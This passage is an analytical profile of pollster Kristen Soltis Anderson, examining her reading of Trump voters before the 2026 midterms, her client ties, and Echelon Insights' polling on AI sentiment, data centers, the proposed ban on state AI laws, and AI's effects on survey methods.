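A bigger problem is that she may have been looking at the wrong voters. Her column was about people who still called themselves Republicans, so it missed Trump voters who had never belonged to the party or had stopped identifying with it. Other pollsters found serious trouble among those voters. Fortune (2026) reported that 31% of independents who voted for Trump in 2024 said they would not do so again. PRRI's *How Dissatisfied Trump Voters View the State of the Country* (2026) found that the share of his 2024 voters with an unfavorable view of him rose from 10% in February 2025 to 19% in May 2026. Morris (2026), in *How Trump's voters feel about him now, by demographic group*, put disapproval at 20% among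 his young, nonwhite and lower-income voters, the groups that had made his 2024 coalition look new.

Some of these people were prepared to vote for the other side. Morris found in an October *Strength In Numbers/Verasight poll* that Trump voters who could not answer two basic questions about politics were three times as likely as other Trump voters to back a Democrat for the House. A Republican who switches moves the margin by twice as much as one who stays home, because the party loses a vote and the Democrats gain one.

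Other skeptics thought the discontent itself was exaggerated. *Why angry ex-Trumpers could be skewing midterm polls* (Crilly, 2026) reported in October that some pollsters feared their samples had too many disenchanted Trump voters, which would overstate the size of a Democratic wave. But Democrats won the midterms, and the polls had underestimated them, according to *How Wrong Were the Midterm Polls?* (Bolt, 2026).

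Anderson was therefore right that Republicans were in trouble, but a Democratic victory does not show that her normies caused it. Democrats would have won whether Republicans stayed home or Trump voters switched sides. Young men have swung heavily toward Democrats since 2024, which suggests that some Trump voters did switch, though part of the swing may come from different people turning out. Measuring how much each contributed will require voter records that show which Trump supporters stayed home.

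### A partisan with clients

A pollster with party and corporate clients has reasons to slant her public analysis or avoid some subjects. Anderson advises corporate and government leaders on what to say as well as what people think. The National Press Foundation also lists her on the advisory boards of ClearPath, a conservative clean-energy group, and the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity, a free-market think tank.

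Her party loyalty is the easier of the two to allow for, because she is open about it and often criticizes her own side. The headline on her February 2018 Examiner column called a Trump plan to send food boxes to poor families "terrible for freedom" but probably popular with the right. This usefully separates her own opinion from her estimate of what voters think. On *The Pollsters*, she also had a Democratic co-host who could challenge her reading of a poll.

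Anderson criticizes her party, but she is not neutral. In both *The Selfie Vote* and the 2026 column, she advises Republicans on how to win. This may be why she concentrated on unenthusiastic Republicans, whom the party could still hope to bring to the polls, and said less about voters who had already left. Her column could give a partial picture even if all its numbers are correct.

Corporate interests are harder for a reader to detect. Neither of her Trump columns depends on the interests of a client her firm has named. But those clients include the drug makers' trade association, and readers would need to know that if she wrote a column on drug prices.

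Readers can check some of her work against published data. Echelon's June 2025 topline gives the exact wording of the Trump-or-party question and the number of people who answered it, and shows that the firm randomized the order of the two main choices, so anyone can repeat the question. PRRI, using a different measure and its own surveys, also found that Trump had lost ground among his supporters. Readers have no similar check on which findings she chooses to write about. Columnists also usually keep their columns after getting an election wrong, whereas a campaign can fire a pollster for misleading numbers.

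## AI in her firm's surveys

Echelon Insights has asked voters about artificial intelligence since July 2023. It often repeats questions word for word, so its results can show whether opinion has changed. Most of this work is the firm's rather than Anderson's own. Avery James and Jack Elbaum wrote the main analysis for the firm's website, while Anderson commented on a poll about state AI laws.

### Voters warmed to AI, then cooled

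*How Do American Voters Feel About AI?*, by James and Elbaum, compares answers to identical questions from July 2023 and August 2025. The share of voters who were worried about AI fell from 49% to 40%, and the share who were scared fell from 29% to 22%. In 2023, voters expected AI to be harmful for humanity by a margin of 3 points, but two years later they expected it to be helpful by 10. The margin by which they expected it to make their own lives better grew from 2 points to 17.

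Chance is a poor explanation for the 9-point fall in worry. Echelon Insights' *July Omnibus 2023* (2023) lists 1,013 voters and a margin of error of 3.9 points. James and Elbaum do not give the size of the August sample, but the surveys just before and after it were similar. Echelon Insights' *July 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025) lists 1,084 voters and a margin of 3.6 points, and Echelon Insights' *September 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025) lists 1,071 and 3.7. (These margins are wider than the simple formula gives because weighting makes a sample behave like a smaller one.) For a change between two separate samples, the margin is about

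√(3.9² + 3.7²) ≈ 5.4 points

so the fall in worry is well outside it. The 13-point swing from harmful to helpful is probably real too. The margin on a change in a lead can be twice as wide, about 11 points here, because a person who switches sides counts twice.

Views of AI improved in some groups but not others. Among voters under 50, the share who said AI would be helpful rose from 42% to 55%, and the share who disagreed fell from 33% to 29%. Older voters moved only to an even split. College graduates became much more positive, but the views of voters without degrees did not change. These subgroup results are less certain. The 2023 sample included only 447 voters under 50, so the 17-point swing in their net opinion has a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

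The firm kept asking the helpful-or-harmful question. "Helpful" still led by 9 points in Echelon Insights' *December 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025), but its lead fell to one point in Echelon Insights' *February 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), and "harmful" led by 7 in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). The two answers were about level again in Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), an edition of the same survey with extra questions for the news outlet. The firm interviewed just over 1,000 voters for each survey and used identical wording for the questions below.

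| | Dec. 11–15, 2025 | Feb. 19–23, 2026 | June 11–14, 2026 | July 9–13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be more helpful for humanity | 42% | 40% | 36% | 38% |
| AI will be more harmful for humanity | 33% | 39% | 43% | 39% |
| Unsure | 24% | 21% | 20% | 23% |
| AI models are very or somewhat reliable | 52% | 49% | 50% | 47% |
| Use AI often or sometimes | 45% | 49% | 46% | 48% |

By the summer of 2026, the optimism of 2025 had gone and opinion was roughly back where it had been in July 2023. The 10-point change in the lead between December and July is just outside the margin of error of about 9 points. Echelon weighted the December, February and June samples to the same model of the 2026 electorate, so a change in target population can't explain the decline, though it might explain changes in the firm's political tribes.

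The June survey probably overstates voters' pessimism about AI. Respondents reached the AI questions after 14 questions about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Six of these asked whether common complaints, such as noise and heavy water use, were true. Six more presented arguments in favor of data centers, but none convinced a majority. In July, the AI questions followed some about the soccer World Cup, and "harmful" led by only one point. The difference between the two months is within the margin of error, but the order of the questions could have contributed to it.

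The June survey also asked whether AI would make respondents' own lives better or worse, and 30% said worse and 28% said better. That is a 19-point change from August 2025. Even if question order caused the whole 6-point difference between June and July on the other question, an effect of that size would account for only about a third of this change.

James and Elbaum suggested that young people might be more enthusiastic about AI because they use it more. In July 2025, 56% of adults under 50 had used ChatGPT in the past year, compared with 25% of older adults. Greater use may help explain the age gap, but it does not explain the decline in 2026, when voters used AI about as often as before. People also felt no better informed about AI. In March 2026, 45% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) they knew a great deal or a good amount about it, compared with 47% the previous April.

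All of Echelon's figures also have a sampling weakness. The firm fills quotas from an online sample exchange instead of drawing respondents at random, which a margin of error assumes it does. People who take surveys online may be more comfortable with technology than other voters, which would make the level of optimism about AI in any one survey doubtful. This matters less for changes between surveys, as long as the firm keeps recruiting in the same way.

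### Different questions, different moods

Between its February and June surveys of likely voters, Echelon also asked adults in general about AI. In Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus Questionnaire* (2026), a survey of 2,012 adults on April 24–28, 45% called AI more of an opportunity and 38% more of a threat. Overall, 53% had a favorable impression of it and 40% an unfavorable one. These numbers come from different questions and a different population than those in the table above, so they aren't evidence of a spring recovery. Someone can also see AI as an opportunity for business and still expect it to harm humanity.

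In April, more respondents expected AI to have a mostly positive effect than a mostly negative one on business efficiency (35% to 17%) and shopping (35% to 18%). More expected a mostly negative effect on schools (35% to 23%) and the cost of living (33% to 15%).

Differently worded questions about the same fear can give different totals. In February, 33% of employed voters were at least somewhat concerned that AI would eliminate their job within five years. In April, 42% of employed adults were at least somewhat concerned that it could replace or reduce the need for the kind of work they did. Fear of unemployment may not have grown, because the April question had no deadline and included milder outcomes.

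Other pollsters' results vary even more. In July 2026, when Echelon found voters evenly split, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reported that 63% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI and 14% were more excited than concerned. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic firm, asked about AI's long-term impact on society and found 39% pessimistic and 18% optimistic. Emerson's question is especially likely to produce a negative result, because a person can be concerned about a technology and still think it will help on balance.

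Repeated questions are a better guide to change. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which used polling from April to August 2025, found Americans increasingly convinced that AI was having a negative impact on the world. This seems to contradict James and Elbaum, who found more optimism in August 2025 than in 2023. But Civiqs followed opinion over five months, while Echelon compared two points two years apart, so optimism could have fallen during those months and still been higher than in 2023. Civiqs also asked about the effect AI was already having, while Echelon asked about the effect it would have.

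FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reports a much larger change. In April 2023, Americans were split 43% to 42% when the polling company Ipsos asked whether government should act to prevent job losses from AI. In January 2026, they agreed that it should by 72% to 18%. The two dates are too far apart to show when opinion moved, but support for government action grew during the same years in which Echelon found Americans becoming more hopeful.

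AI is still a minor issue in elections. Only 2% of voters in the July 2026 survey called it the biggest issue facing the country, compared with 29% for the cost of living. Voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI by 47% to 30%. Another 22% were unsure, compared with 1% who were unsure about his performance overall.

### Data centers

Voters object more strongly to AI data centers near their homes than to AI in general. In February, they opposed a data center in their community by 46% to 35%. In June, they opposed "a data center to power artificial intelligence" by 62% to 27%. Part of the difference comes from mentioning AI. In the February survey, 41% said they would be less likely to support a data center if it trained AI models, but only 24% said so if it powered searches and video streaming.

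The June survey allows a cleaner comparison because it asked the same people about both kinds of data center. After reading arguments on the subject, 40% supported a data center for digital services and 31% supported one for AI. The arguments raised support for an AI data center by only 4 points. About three-quarters of voters believed data centers used too much local water. Echelon tested a message calling this a "false idea" based on a mathematical error, and 27% found it convincing, the lowest share for any of the six favorable arguments. The most successful argument was about tax revenue for schools and roads, which 42% found convincing.

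Wording does not explain all of the opposition. Emerson repeated one of its own questions and found that opposition had grown since December 2025, including from 28% to 37% among people with a high school degree.

Much of the resistance is conditional, however. In Echelon Insights' *August 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026), likely voters favored a ban on data centers near them by 52% to 33%, but preferred to allow them when the question included offers on electricity rates and property taxes. Higher costs can also weaken support. In a poll for Politico cited by FiftyPlusOne, nearly a third of people who supported a local data center changed their minds if it would add $5 a month to household costs.

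### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. A week later, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates children's media and campaigns for online safety, released a poll of 1,022 voters it had conducted with Echelon. According to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 59% opposed putting the ban in the bill, and Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%.

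Anderson said in the announcement that voters worried about what AI-generated content could do to children and "don't want the federal government to tell states what they can and can't do." She was describing voters' opinions, not her own view of AI's dangers. The second half is a little too broad, because 73% of respondents wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. They objected to Washington blocking the states, not to federal rules.

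Common Sense Media, the client, opposed the ban. Earlier that month it had led 77 organizations in asking Congress to reject the ban, and its chief executive called it "reckless" in the announcement. Some of the poll's questions are also worded against the ban. The most striking result is that 81% agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." The statement presents the ban as forced inaction and gives no reason to support it. Supporters of the ban argued that companies would struggle to follow 50 different sets of rules, but none of the questions in the announcement mentions that argument.

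The effect of the wording is visible within the poll itself:

| Question | All voters | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that states should not have to "sit on the sidelines" | 81% | 78% |
| Say Congress should not block state laws because this could weaken protections for children | 70% | 68% |
| Oppose a ten-year ban in the budget bill | 59% | 50% |

The same voters answered all three questions, so differences between samples can't explain the gaps. The plainest question produced 22 points less opposition than the most loaded one, and 28 points less among Republicans. Its 59% is therefore the best estimate of the three, though it may be somewhat high if respondents had already answered questions about sexualized AI content and children. The announcement does not give the question order. The survey also found that 52% were less likely to support the budget bill because of the ban, but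 this is weak evidence about votes because people who already disliked the bill could have given the same answer.

Surveys that Echelon conducted without this client suggest that voters did want regulation. In its standard question, Echelon asks whether regulation of AI "is necessary to protect the public interest" or "could do more harm than good for a new industry." Voters chose regulation by 59% to 27% in August 2025, up from 2023, and Republicans did so by 57% to 31%. Voters overall chose it by 66% to 22% in December and 65% to 22% in February 2026.

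This wording is also slightly uneven, since it states the benefit of regulation more firmly than the harm. James and Elbaum also thought some of the rise since 2023 might have come from voters no longer seeing AI as a new industry. If so, the phrase "new industry" was influencing answers less, and voters had not necessarily changed their minds about regulation. But a second question in February avoided the phrase, and 59% were more worried that policymakers would not go far enough, compared with 24% who feared they would go too far. When the Common Sense poll asked voters to choose between protecting children and avoiding regulation for the sake of growth, only 7% chose avoiding regulation.

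Concern about children does not depend on the client's wording either. In June 2026, voters supported a law limiting AI to people over 16 by 68% to 18%. None of these later questions covered whether states or Washington should write the rules, so they support the poll's finding about regulation better than its finding about the ban. One possible reason for wanting states involved is low confidence in the federal government. In a January 2026 Fox News poll cited by FiftyPlusOne, only 36% of voters had a great deal of or some confidence in its ability to regulate AI properly.

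On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and the budget bill became law without it. The poll gave opponents a useful number, especially for Republican senators, but 77 organizations were already campaigning against the ban, so the poll's influence is impossible to isolate.

### AI and polling

Anderson also discussed what AI means for polling as a guest on the podcast *Central Air* in 2026. In *The Gen Z Takeover (feat. Kristen Soltis Anderson)*, the host, Barro, introduces a conversation about polling "amid the death of the phone call and the rise of AI." "The death of the phone call" matches a forecast Anderson made in 2010. In a February 2026 YouGov poll reported by FiftyPlusOne, 42% of adults said they never answered calls from unknown numbers and 5% said they always did. Thirty years ago, pollsters could get 30% to 40% of the people they called to complete an interview.

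Online surveys solve that problem but are easier to contaminate with AI. A panel member who wants the reward can have a chatbot fill in the answers, and a fraudster can do the same with many accounts. Some researchers also use language models to simulate respondents, such as a 60-year-old Republican from Ohio. Simulated respondents are cheap, but a model trained on past opinion could easily miss a new change, such as the decline in optimism about AI in 2026.

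Echelon matches its online respondents to voter files, asks questions designed to catch inattentive people, and removes those who answer more than a third of the questions in less than a third of the usual time. Matching makes it harder to invent respondents, because each one needs the name and zip code of a registered voter. But matching can't show who wrote the answers, and a program can pass the speed check by waiting.
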